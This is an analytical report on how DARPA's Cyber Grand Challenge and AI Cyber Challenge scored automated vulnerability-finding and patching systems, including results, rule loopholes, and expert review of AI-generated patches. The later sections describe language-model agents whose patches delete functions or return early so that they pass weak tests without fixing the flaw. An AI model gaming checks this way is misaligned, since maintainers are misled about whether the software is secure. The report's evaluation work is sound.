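When a system submitted a patch, the service went offline for the whole of the next round, and the patched version started running in the round after that. While offline, the service scored zero and rivals could inspect the patch. The organisers wanted to reproduce the disruption of taking a real service offline and to discourage teams from constantly replacing programs.

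Patching a service under successful attack earns more points than leaving it unpatched only if the attack would otherwise last more than two rounds, counting from the round in which patching takes the service down. This assumes that the patch works, that the service otherwise has perfect availability, and that no attacks by its own team add to the score. If the attack would last T rounds, the unpatched service earns 1 point per round, or T in total. The patched service earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 2(T − 1) in total, which is greater than T only when T is greater than 2. At two rounds the totals are equal, and at three the patched service earns 4 points and the unpatched service 3.

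Patching a service before any attack loses a team 2 points immediately and saves 1 point for each round of attack it prevents. Competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 services, or 24 per cent. At that rate, patching every service in advance raises a team's score only if an average successful attack would last more than about eight rounds.

DARPA's round-by-round scores make it possible to estimate how long attacks actually lasted. They cover 1,422 service-rounds, counting each service once for every round it was in play, and at least one attack succeeded in 259 of them. That is about 13 rounds for each of the 20 vulnerable services, so a prompt response to an attack was well worth the downtime. Even patching everything could have paid if the patches had been flawless and in place before the attacks began. It would have cost 164 points in downtime, against up to 259 lost to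 attacks. (The final multiplied all scores by 100, so these figures correspond to 16,400 and 25,900 on the scoreboard.)

Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's system, produced patches for 78 services, but ten patches had to be withdrawn because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Its developers had chosen to patch nearly everything because competitors had crashed about 70 per cent of the programs in the qualifier. They expected a similar share to be exploited in the final, although a successful attack now had to gain control or steal data, not just cause a crash. The team lost about 17,000 points on the final scoreboard because of downtime after patches.

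A system that waited for an attack before patching had to recognise when one had succeeded. Team Shellphish found that crash reports were an unreliable sign of this and that replaying network traffic to check was hard. The team later calculated that it would have scored 271,506 points and won if it had patched each service just after attacking it, on the assumption that rivals might copy the attack. That estimate was made with hindsight and assumes that rivals would not have changed their behaviour.

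### Results and the winner's idle rounds

The scores and the attack record did not rank the teams in the same order.

| Team | System | Points | Services it exploited | Its services that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| TECHx | Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepRed | Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
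| CodeJitsu | Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| CSDS | Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Disekt | Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most services and lost data or control on the fewest, but finished third because of its patching. Xandra exploited only four services and came second. *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by GrammaTech, one of the organisations behind Xandra, describes Xandra's performance as good in defence and availability and average in attack, a combination that the scoring formula rewarded.

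By either of two estimates, a system that did nothing throughout the contest would have finished third and won $750,000. Team Shellphish put its score at 255,678, assuming that an attack that had worked against any competitor would keep working against an unpatched service. Counting only the rounds in which some attack succeeded gives 258,500. The true score might have been lower, because some systems may have held back attacks that no longer worked against their patched rivals.

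Mayhem came close to testing in practice how a system that did nothing would score. It captured its last flag in round 49 and was not working for most of the second half, when nobody was allowed to repair it. From round 50 to the end it scored 125,028 points, compared with 125,300 for a hypothetical system doing nothing. The two scores were identical for 24 consecutive rounds near the end. Xandra, which was still working, scored 126,566 over the same period and reduced Mayhem's lead of 9,544 points by only 1,538.

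ForAllSecure therefore won on its performance in the first half. The second half also shows that the total score poorly separated a working system from an idle one when few attacks were succeeding. The final ranking is at best a rough measure of the systems' ability to defend software.

The individual proofs are better evidence of ability, because each one shows a machine exploiting a program that it had not seen before the event. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) includes a summary by Chris Eagle, one of the organisers. Machines exploited unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 vulnerable services. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, and Eagle counted only one legitimate success against the heap, a more complicated region of memory. However, one machine proved a version of the "crackaddr" flaw in the Sendmail mail program, which researchers had studied as an example of a flaw that automatic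 tools could not find.

Mayhem then entered DEF CON's contest against human teams and finished last of 15. The machine tournament had compared the systems only with one another, so its scores did not measure how far they were behind human teams.

### How teams exploited and misread the rules

The organisers wanted patches that corrected specific mistakes, not general protective code that made flaws harder to exploit, so they penalised extra memory and processor time. But many contest programs were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To compensate, the organisers padded every program with a PDF document and a calculation that checked the document's contents.

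Neither addition was needed for the program to work. Teams could discover this in practice sessions, delete the padding and use the freed resources for general defences. As a result, many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals. The performance score was meant to measure how efficient a patch was, but it also depended on how much padding a team had removed.

One team put a decoy in most of its patched programs, an obvious buffer overflow that appeared exploitable on ordinary analysis computers but could not be reached on the contest hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Other teams added hidden back doors to their patches so that they could attack anyone who copied them, though nobody did.

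Decoys and other traps also made patches harder to inspect. The organisers gave teams access to rivals' patched programs partly so that they could find mistakes in them, but teams could include code designed to crash or slow down an opponent's analysis tools. Team Shellphish did not dare run its more demanding analysis on rivals' patches. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another had introduced by accident, but because thorough inspection was risky, this is only weak evidence that the patches were sound.

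Failed attacks carried no penalty, and a system could launch up to ten attacks per round against each rival's copy of a service. One system sometimes guessed at the secret data. It was right once, but at least twice it replaced a working attack with guesses that failed. Another team's attacks left the victim's program in an endless loop after scoring, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other services. The organisers had limited attacks to stop teams from flooding one another with traffic, but had not anticipated these loops.

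Only two teams fielded network filters, which the organisers had expected teams to overuse. Those filters did little more than cut off traffic that appeared to refer to the secret page. Most teams did not risk using filters because they could not predict how much this would reduce their performance scores. The final therefore revealed little about automated network defence, one of the five abilities to be assessed under DARPA's rules.

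Unneeded patches were a more common error. One system replaced all but three of its services, apparently regardless of whether anyone had attacked them, and another replaced half. A third generally waited for signs of an attack, but left faulty patches in place even when they had reduced availability to zero. Shortly before the event, its developers had removed the code that responded to such problems.

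Limited practice probably contributed to these failures. DARPA had provided a simulated opponent, but it usually played for only about 30 minutes, or five rounds, at unannounced times. A fault that appeared only after hours of continuous operation could easily go undetected until the final.

### Lessons for designing a score

Price and colleagues recommend that designers try to exploit a scoring formula before competitors do. Designers can calculate what a team would score if it did nothing, only defended, only attacked or mixed strategies. This exercise had already led the Cyber Grand Challenge's designers to require a successful defence in the qualifier and to penalise patching in the final. But the reward for inaction in the final also depended on how many flaws the machines would find, so designers would need to test each strategy at several plausible success rates, including low ones,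 to see how large that reward might become.

The second recommendation is to make measurements reproducible, so that replaying a round with the same inputs gives the same scores. DARPA controlled the contest's random numbers through a single starting value, or seed. It calculated the seed from phrases from all seven teams and a phrase of its own that it had committed to in advance, so no participant could choose the seed.

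Computer performance was harder to control. Team Shellphish compared the teams' availability in the first round of each service, before anyone could have patched it. The averages should have been equal, but they ranged from 0.9985 for CSDS to 0.9824 for Shellphish. The team calculated that swapping the highest and lowest averages would change those two teams' relative scores by 3.2 per cent, more than the gap between second and third place.

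Shellphish assumed that teams could not influence these first-round figures, but this may be wrong, because a team's services shared a computer and a badly performing patch could slow the others. When Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its previously patched services collapsed. It withdrew every patch, and its score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next. Mechanical Phish may therefore have caused some of its apparent bad luck. But a score that mixes the effects of several patches makes it hard for a competitor to tell which one is at fault.

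The organisers also concluded that they should have explained their measurements more clearly. They published the formula but withheld the code that measured performance, fearing that teams would manipulate it. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave competitors a way to estimate the results and warned that the official measurements were more precise. DARPA reported that processor-time estimates from a tool it released differed from its own measurements by an average of only 0.5 per cent in 100 test runs, so good estimates were possible for at least some programs. Even so, Price and colleagues decided that the secrecy had caused too much confusion.

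The organisers' last recommendation is to avoid scoring by wall-clock time, the time a task takes from start to finish. They had used it in the final to capture delays caused by network filters. For programs that finish quickly, small differences in network traffic or operating system scheduling can change the result considerably. The organisers tried counting the filter computer's processor cycles instead, but those measurements varied too much under Linux. They obtained repeatable wall-clock times only after moving the contest infrastructure to another operating system, FreeBSD, and carefully tuning it.

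## How the AI Cyber Challenge tested systems on real open-source software

Each system in the AI Cyber Challenge worked separately on copies of well-known open-source projects and received their source code. The systems did not attack one another, unlike the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the 2025 final, using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. The group includes members of the winning team and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA, so it was well informed but not independent.

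### Real projects in place of toy programs

The scored tasks in the final came from 24 projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest, libexif, reads the information that cameras store in photographs and has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million. Others included curl, which transfers data over networks, and several medical programs. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined DARPA as co-sponsor in March 2024, partly to ensure that the contest addressed health care, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

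Unlike the DECREE programs of 2016, these projects involved files, complicated document formats and large build systems. The planted flaws were also more varied, with 34 types from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One type is path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program access files outside the folder it should be using. Such a flaw does not normally crash the program, but the organisers could still detect many of these flaws automatically by running the code with sanitizers, which are added checks that stop a program when it does something forbidden.

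Real software also gave the organisers less control, because nobody knows how many flaws a program such as Wireshark contains. The organisers could calculate what share of the planted flaws the systems found, but for real flaws they could only count the ones found and couldn't tell how many the systems had missed.

### Planting flaws that models had not seen

Language models learn from public text, including source code, bug reports and published repairs. If the organisers had reused a published flaw, a system might have scored by recalling the repair. To prevent this, they wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. A few others were real, unpublished flaws that the organisers had come across while preparing the tasks, or that an automatic testing service had found but not reported. The official total of "synthetic" vulnerabilities therefore seems to include a few real ones.

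DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) describes how the organisers hid planted flaws in the semifinal. They replaced each project's commit history with one large initial commit, followed by a series of smaller ones. Some of these smaller commits were harmless, and none introduced more than one planted flaw. A system had to identify the commit that introduced each flaw it reported. Fewer than a third of the planted flaws were based on existing flaws.

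The semifinal rules allowed teams to look for added code by comparing a modified project with its public version, because the organisers expected the rewritten project histories to make the comparison less useful. DARPA banned this for the final. The rules also prohibited models that worked as lookup tables of projects and their flaws, and attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. DARPA did not disclose the projects until the round began.

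Details in the study by Zhang and colleagues show that these precautions had gaps. One task used the logging library Log4j as it stood in July 2013, with a flaw that let attackers inject expressions. The date and type of flaw match Log4Shell, which received worldwide news coverage in 2021, so the models' training data probably contained many descriptions of it. Three other flaws were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting the labelled code.

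The size of a code change was another possible clue. In tasks that asked systems to examine a change, the change was 163 to 1,407 lines long when the organisers had planted a flaw, and about 3,200 to more than a million lines long when they had not. A system could have used this difference to decide where to search hardest, although there is no evidence that any did.

### What a system had to do

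The organisers kept the projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, and imitated ordinary software development there. When they marked a new release, the contest software sent a "full scan" task, in which systems had to find and repair flaws anywhere in the project. When they merged a change, the software sent a "delta scan" task, which covered only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. For example, a change to a configuration file could expose an old flaw by switching on code that no input could previously reach.

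The scored round had 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. According to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on its system, competing systems had 12 hours for each full scan and six for each delta scan, and might have to handle eight tasks at once.

Each system ran in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Teams had no access to their systems during the round, so they could not repair them. The systems could reach the contest server, approved commercial language models and the files needed to build the projects, but not the rest of the internet.

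A system could send back four kinds of answer.

| Answer | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes a flaw | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict | A judgement on whether a warning from an analysis tool is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement that a proof, a patch or a warning concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

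Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and often raise false alarms, which developers then have to check. To test whether the systems could do this checking, the organisers sent out 13 warnings during the final in SARIF, a standard format for such reports. Eight were correct and five were false. A system had to give a reason for its verdict on each warning, but only the verdict affected the score.

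Bundles tested whether a system could connect its findings. A maintainer who receives 20 crashing inputs and 15 patches needs to know which patch goes with which input.

### Two faults corrected after the semifinal

The semifinal took place in August 2024. DARPA (2024) reported that it had tested nearly 40 systems on five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. The seven best teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

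In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself. This was a fault in the design, because a system that was good at repairing code but poor at finding crashes had little chance to show its repair skill. In the final, a team could score with a patch without proving the flaw itself.

After a task's deadline, the scoring software tested each patch against every known crashing input for the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. In an example from DARPA, three teams and the organisers produce five such inputs for one flaw, and a patch must stop all five. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) argues that this encouraged teams to fix the underlying mistake, since a patch that merely filtered out one input would fail.

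However, the check tested a patch only against the proofs that had been collected. Rivals produced their inputs without seeing the patch, so a patch could block all of them and still fail against a new one. A patch for a real flaw that nobody had proved earned nothing and counted as an error. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's proofs could also defeat its rivals' patches and so reduce those rivals' accuracy.

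DARPA relied on rules and later review to deal with patches that passed the tests by hiding a problem without solving it. The rules banned such patches. For example, if a program released the same piece of memory twice, a system was not allowed to fix it by deleting every instruction that releases memory. Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, the final did not penalise patches that slowed a program down.

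The semifinal's other fault was that each project took too much work to prepare. The organisers had written their own packaging for building, running and testing the software. For the final they switched to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested open-source software by fuzzing since 2016. OSS-Fuzz already had build instructions and harnesses for many projects, and its staff helped add important ones that it did not yet cover. The number of projects rose from five to 28, including those in five unscored tasks.

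The contest drew most of its material from OSS-Fuzz, a public service, so finalists could prepare even though they did not know which projects would appear. Five of the seven collected useful test inputs from OSS-Fuzz and other public sources beforehand. Years of fuzzing had also presumably removed many of the easier real flaws.

DARPA also relaxed its rules on language models for the final. It had banned custom models in the semifinal because it wanted to find out what existing commercial ones could do. Finalists could train their own models if the organisers approved them in advance and could reproduce them.

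### The three unscored rounds

Before the final, teams had to take part in three rounds that did not count. Kim and colleagues list how the workload grew.

| Round | Opened in 2025 | Tasks | Most tasks at once | Time for a delta scan | Time for a full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exhibition | 1 April | 2 | 2 | 48 hours | No full scans |
| Second exhibition | 6 May | 15 | 4 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
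| Third exhibition | 5 June | 30 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Scored final | 26 June | 53 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

(Kim and colleagues give 55 tasks for the final. The table uses DARPA's figure of 53, which matches the count by Zhang and colleagues.)

The exhibition rounds let the organisers check that their software could communicate with the teams' systems, and gave the teams data on how those systems performed. The rounds ran under the same conditions as the final, so teams could not step in when something broke. The organisers had already run several rounds on their own between January and March. Zhang and colleagues report that both sides found and fixed problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

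Teams therefore had much more realistic practice than in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Even so, the final had nearly twice as many tasks as the largest rehearsal and lasted about 143 hours. One finalist, Lacrosse, scored only early in the final, and its system was largely inactive afterward.

### Points, time and accuracy

DARPA calculated a score for each task and added the scores together:

task score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)

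A proof was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a verdict up to 1. Each lost value steadily as time passed, to a minimum of half. The time factor was

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

The clock for a verdict started when the organisers sent the warning. DARPA (2025) said it deliberately weighted the scoring to favour repairing flaws over merely finding them. Zhang and colleagues add that verdicts earned the fewest points because judging a warning is partly subjective.

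A correct bundle containing a proof and a patch earned half their combined value, in addition to the points the proof and patch had earned separately. Linking a warning added 1 point if the bundle also had a proof, 2 if it had a patch and 3 if it had both. A bundle could earn at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. Systems could revise bundles until the deadline, with no time penalty beyond the value the proof and patch had already lost.

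If a bundle contained an incorrect link, its value was deducted rather than added. Zhang and colleagues put the largest possible deduction at 7 points, but DARPA's scoring guide sets the bonus for the warning to zero if any link is wrong. Under the rule as written, the deduction could be at most 4 points.

The accuracy multiplier depended on r, the share of a system's counted submissions in that task that were accurate:

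accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

| Accurate share of submissions | Share of the task score lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% |

Errors included proofs that did not reliably cause a crash, patches that removed no known flaw, duplicate patches, wrong or superseded verdicts, and incorrect bundles. Working duplicate proofs did not count as errors. Patches that built properly but broke one of the program's ordinary functions did not count either, because developers routinely submit a patch, see it fail an automatic test and try again.

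Suppose a system receives a full scan with a 12-hour limit. It proves a flaw after three hours, when the time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a working patch after six hours and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Also at six hours, it confirms a correct warning about the same flaw that the organisers sent at four hours. Six of the eight hours available for the verdict remain, so it earns 0.5 + 6/16 = 0.875. The system links all three in a bundle worth 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 = 6.125.

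These four answers are worth 13.25 points in total, and the system keeps all the points if it has made no mistakes. If it has also submitted four useless patches, r is 50 per cent and the score falls to 12.42. With 12 useless patches, r is 25 per cent and the score is 9.06.

The first few mistakes lower the score very little. In this example, one useless patch would subtract about 0.02 points, while a successful patch for another flaw in the project would add at least 3, even at the deadline. A guess with a 1 per cent chance of success would therefore raise the expected score. After four failures, the next one would subtract about 0.43 points, so a guess worth 3 points would need roughly a one in seven chance of success to be worth submitting.

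The formula therefore discouraged teams from flooding the server with guesses, as DARPA intended, but it penalized moderate error rates only lightly. When four of eight submissions were good, the deduction was 6 per cent, which probably understates how much a maintainer would mind having to read all eight. Still, the formula penalized errors more heavily than the 2016 formula did, and a system that submitted nothing scored zero.

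### The ranking, and how Theori lost second place

DARPA announced the results at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide deck by the contest's manager, Carney, includes the complete scoreboard. The penalty column below is the difference between the sum of each team's points and its final score.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score | Accurate submissions |
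|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | −0.42 | 392.76 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | −0.64 | 219.35 | 89% |
| Theori | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | −16.32 | 210.68 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | −13.51 | 153.70 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | −0.12 | 135.89 | 95% |
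| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | −0.33 | 105.03 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | −1.14 | 9.59 | 43% |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize by a margin too large for any accuracy penalty to threaten. The penalty did decide second place. Before it was applied, Theori, a team of AI and security specialists from the United States and South Korea, led the security company Trail of Bits by 227.00 points to 219.99. Theori then lost 16.32 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.64, so Theori finished third, 8.67 points behind, and received $1.5 million less.

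Theori's errors were mostly bad patches. Excluding duplicates, 43 of its 63 counted patches failed, compared with five of Trail of Bits' 24. The two systems therefore produced nearly the same number of good patches, 20 and 19. Theori's bad patches were concentrated in a few tasks. Because DARPA applied the multiplier to each task separately, the penalty fell mainly on those tasks and barely affected the rest of Theori's score. Applying the formula once, to Theori's overall accuracy of 44 per cent, would have lowered its score by about 22 points.

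Theori would not necessarily have come second under a rule with no penalty for errors. Other teams had built their systems to be cautious because errors lost them points, and might otherwise have submitted more patches.

Bundles supplied more than a third of Team Atlanta's points. A team that could both prove and repair a flaw earned 50% more points for linking the proof to the patch, so the bundle score largely repeated the scores for proofs and patches. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but earned few points for patches, and therefore few for bundles, and finished sixth.

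In its announcement, DARPA credited the winner, Team Atlanta, with the highest rate of accurate submissions. According to Carney's scoreboard, Shellphish was more accurate, at 94.8 per cent to Team Atlanta's 91.3 per cent.

### How many flaws the systems found

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the final. Carney's slides listed 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now lists 63 because, according to an editor's note, the contest's administrator revised the number after a further review.

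| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The number of flaws found was 54 in both versions, so the seven that DARPA removed from the total were presumably ones that no system had found. DARPA did not say why it had originally counted them, but they may have belonged to the five tasks that had no harnesses and did not affect the score. Zhang and colleagues, using the organisers' data, also count 63 planted flaws in the 48 scored tasks, so the later figure is better.

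The corrected announcement contains two errors. It refers to the final's "63 challenges", but the final had 53 tasks and 63 planted flaws. It also says that teams patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities they identified, but they patched 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found.

The totals, including the 86 per cent in DARPA's announcement, combine the results of seven systems. Team Atlanta had 43 proofs accepted, more than any other team, and some of those may have been for real flaws rather than planted ones. No single system therefore found more than 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68 per cent, so someone who installed only the winning system had no reason to expect 86 per cent.

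The rise from 37 to 86 per cent between the two rounds is also hard to interpret. The systems had another year of development and newer language models. But the projects and planted flaws were different, the organisers had changed the rules on patches, and the finalists had been through three rehearsals. DARPA did not run the 2024 systems on the 2025 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better systems and how much from changes to the test.

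Counts of the real flaws also vary. DARPA reported 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. The maintainers of one C project had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. Teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws across ten projects, with ten of the flaws in C and 15 in Java, and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

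Neither source explains the difference. DARPA's number dates from the day of the announcement, and according to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. Zhang and colleagues had access to data that the organisers kept updating, so their higher number may be more complete. It may also reflect a different way of deciding when two crashes have the same cause. Three of the 25 are integer overflows in one program, shadowsocks-libev, and 13 of the 15 Java flaws are in two document libraries, PDFBox and POI.

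Many of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use such a flaw to stop a service, but the flaw alone would not give the attacker control or reveal data. The contest required only a reproducible crash, so the flaws counted in the totals of 18 and 25 were not necessarily shown to be exploitable. All seven systems found at least one real flaw, including Lacrosse's, which scored fewer than ten points.

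## What the AI Cyber Challenge scores measured and what they missed

Zhang and colleagues investigated why the finalists' results differed so widely, which the scoreboard does not show. They used the finalists' code, the organisers' database and interviews with the organisers. Six teams also answered their questions in meetings, and one replied by email. At least two security experts independently read each team's code.

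Zhang and colleagues' study lists 21 authors, many of whom had a stake in the contest. Six work for Kudu Dynamics, the contest's operator, and others come from organisations behind three of the finalists: Georgia Tech (Team Atlanta), Texas A&M University (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) and Smart Information Flow Technologies (Lacrosse). These authors might prefer to blame poor results on breakdowns rather than weak methods. But the study also reports failures in the winning system and finds that much of the test was easy, which neither the winners nor the organisers had an interest in saying.

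### Staying in operation for 143 hours

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse scored only in the early phases. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this pattern and the teams' accounts of what broke that stability explains most of the gap between the teams.

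Wireshark, which arrived in the third phase, was the most likely cause of trouble for both Trail of Bits and Theori. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up 20.9 gigabytes, and a system needed about a terabyte of disk space for everything it compiled. A system that managed its disks badly could fill them and crash. Theori's system was still reporting language-model activity on a first-phase task during the third phase, so it may also have failed to clear finished work.

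Lacrosse's developers traced its failure to the scheduler, the machine that assigned work to all the others. It ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw and nothing else.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in how its system submitted patches. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), written by a team member, explains that the team had put stability ahead of new ideas because its semifinal system had stopped working on projects that failed to build. But the organisers announced their final rulings on duplicates and accuracy only around the time of the third rehearsal. Very close to the deadline, the team then wrote new components for choosing and submitting patches, which left little time to test them.

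The winning system failed silently on both tasks built from POI, a Java library for office documents. Those tasks contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. During them, the system sent only automatic messages confirming that it was still running.

Before DARPA released any data, Trail of Bits (2025) suggested that accuracy had decided its second place. Accuracy did put it ahead of Theori, but does not explain why it finished 173 points behind Team Atlanta, because the two teams had similar accuracy rates (89 and 91 per cent of submissions). Trail of Bits also pointed out that the top two teams had spent the most on language models. This is weak evidence that spending won the contest, because any system that stopped working would also have stopped spending.

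The evidence that reliability affected the scores is strongest for Lacrosse, whose developers identified the crash themselves. For Trail of Bits and Theori, the evidence is mainly timing. Team Atlanta also used a wider range of techniques than most of its rivals, and the score does not separate the benefit of those techniques from that of staying in operation.

DARPA wanted systems that could work without people, so testing reliability was reasonable. Team Atlanta wrote that the format required "extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches". But a software maintainer using one of these systems could add a disk or restart a scheduler, so the ranking is a poor guide to which system would find and repair the most flaws with someone there to keep it running.

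### How much of the test ordinary tools could pass

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were by trying simpler tools on them. To find the flaws, they ran standard fuzzers in parallel and let them share useful inputs. To repair them, they used two agents, programs in which a language model reads code, edits it and tries again when a test fails. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Team Atlanta's system.

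Fuzzing by itself found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 and MultiRetrieval 31, and together they repaired 36 distinct flaws. The table compares these results with those of the finalists, counting a flaw as found or repaired if any of the seven finalists' systems did so. The figures for flaws found combine DARPA's total of 54 with the study's count of 22 that the finalists found and fuzzing missed.

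| Planted flaws handled by | Finding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Both the simple tools and the finalists | 32 | 27 |
| The finalists only | 22 | 16 |
| The simple tools only | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 63 |

More than half of the planted flaws were therefore within reach of a technique that predates language models. For comparison, Trail of Bits came second with 28 valid proofs and 19 good patches. However, nobody knows whether the simple tools would have done as well in the contest. The patching agents received a crashing input for every flaw, whereas the finalists' systems usually had to find one first while handling up to eight tasks at once.

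These working conditions probably explain most of the nine cases in which the simple agents repaired a flaw and the finalists did not. In one Wireshark task, MultiRetrieval could produce a correct patch when run separately, but inside Team Atlanta's system it had 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark used most of that time.

Finalists also lost proofs because of small differences in testing. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, crashed the program only the second time it received the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once and discarded a valid proof because it didn't crash the program. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d could be detected only with a particular sanitizer, which only Trail of Bits' system used successfully.

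The organisers made some of the flaws easy on purpose. They put several into shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting round internet censorship, to test whether systems could repair flaws and recognise duplicates. Its five flaws were the same mistake repeated in one long function, and some systems fixed all five with a single patch. All five counted towards the total of 63, though they were hardly independent tests. Many of the flaws that a fuzzer could find arrived in the third phase or later, so only teams whose systems were still running could score from them. With harder flaws, scores might have depended less on reliability.

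*AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by curl's lead developer, who had no part in the contest, calls the flaws planted in curl "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. Three were crude errors in handlers for invented network protocols, including one the organisers named "totallyfineprotocl". Another copied a web header of any length into a 64-byte buffer. He suspected that many current tools could find such flaws, though he had looked little at the other projects.

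The fuzzers and all seven finalists failed to trigger two of the six flaws in curl. Triggering them required input that had gone through steps such as encryption, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. A flaw can be obvious to someone reading the code and still be hard to trigger. A system earned points for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that caused a crash, so the proof scores partly measured skill at constructing such inputs.

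Some of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and others required text that would pass through several conversions before it reached the faulty code. Random changes to an input rarely produce either. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of what the finalists' systems added, partly because the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used little besides these models and ordinary fuzzing and still found flaws that fuzzing missed. But 15 of the 22 were in delta scans, where the task pointed to the code that had changed. There is much less evidence that these systems could find difficult flaws in a whole project without such a hint.

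The scores for judging warnings are even less informative. A system that called all 13 warnings correct would have been right eight times. 42-b3yond-6ug had the best result with ten, and Shellphish got nine. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had their systems answer only when a warning matched a flaw they had already proved. This was a sensible way to avoid errors, but it meant their systems could never identify a false alarm.

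### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

In the reference experiment, a patch first had to compile, pass the project's own tests and stop the crash. At least two security experts then judged whether it fixed the flaw without breaking anything else.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Patches that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
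| Of these, judged wrong by experts | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Correct patches | 33 | 31 |

Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 84 per cent of the flaws but correctly repaired 52 per cent. The checks alone would also have ranked MultiRetrieval above Claude Code, because more of its patches passed, even though fewer were correct.

One of the wrong patches was for libavif, a library that reads and writes images. The patch stopped the crash but gave some pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in converting between colour formats. The project's tests did not cover this, so the patch passed.

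*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, calls a patch that passes such checks "plausible" and warns that it may only suppress a symptom. During development, the team noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or made it return early, and that these could pass when a project had few tests. The team therefore started with the agents that were more likely to be right, even if they were slower.

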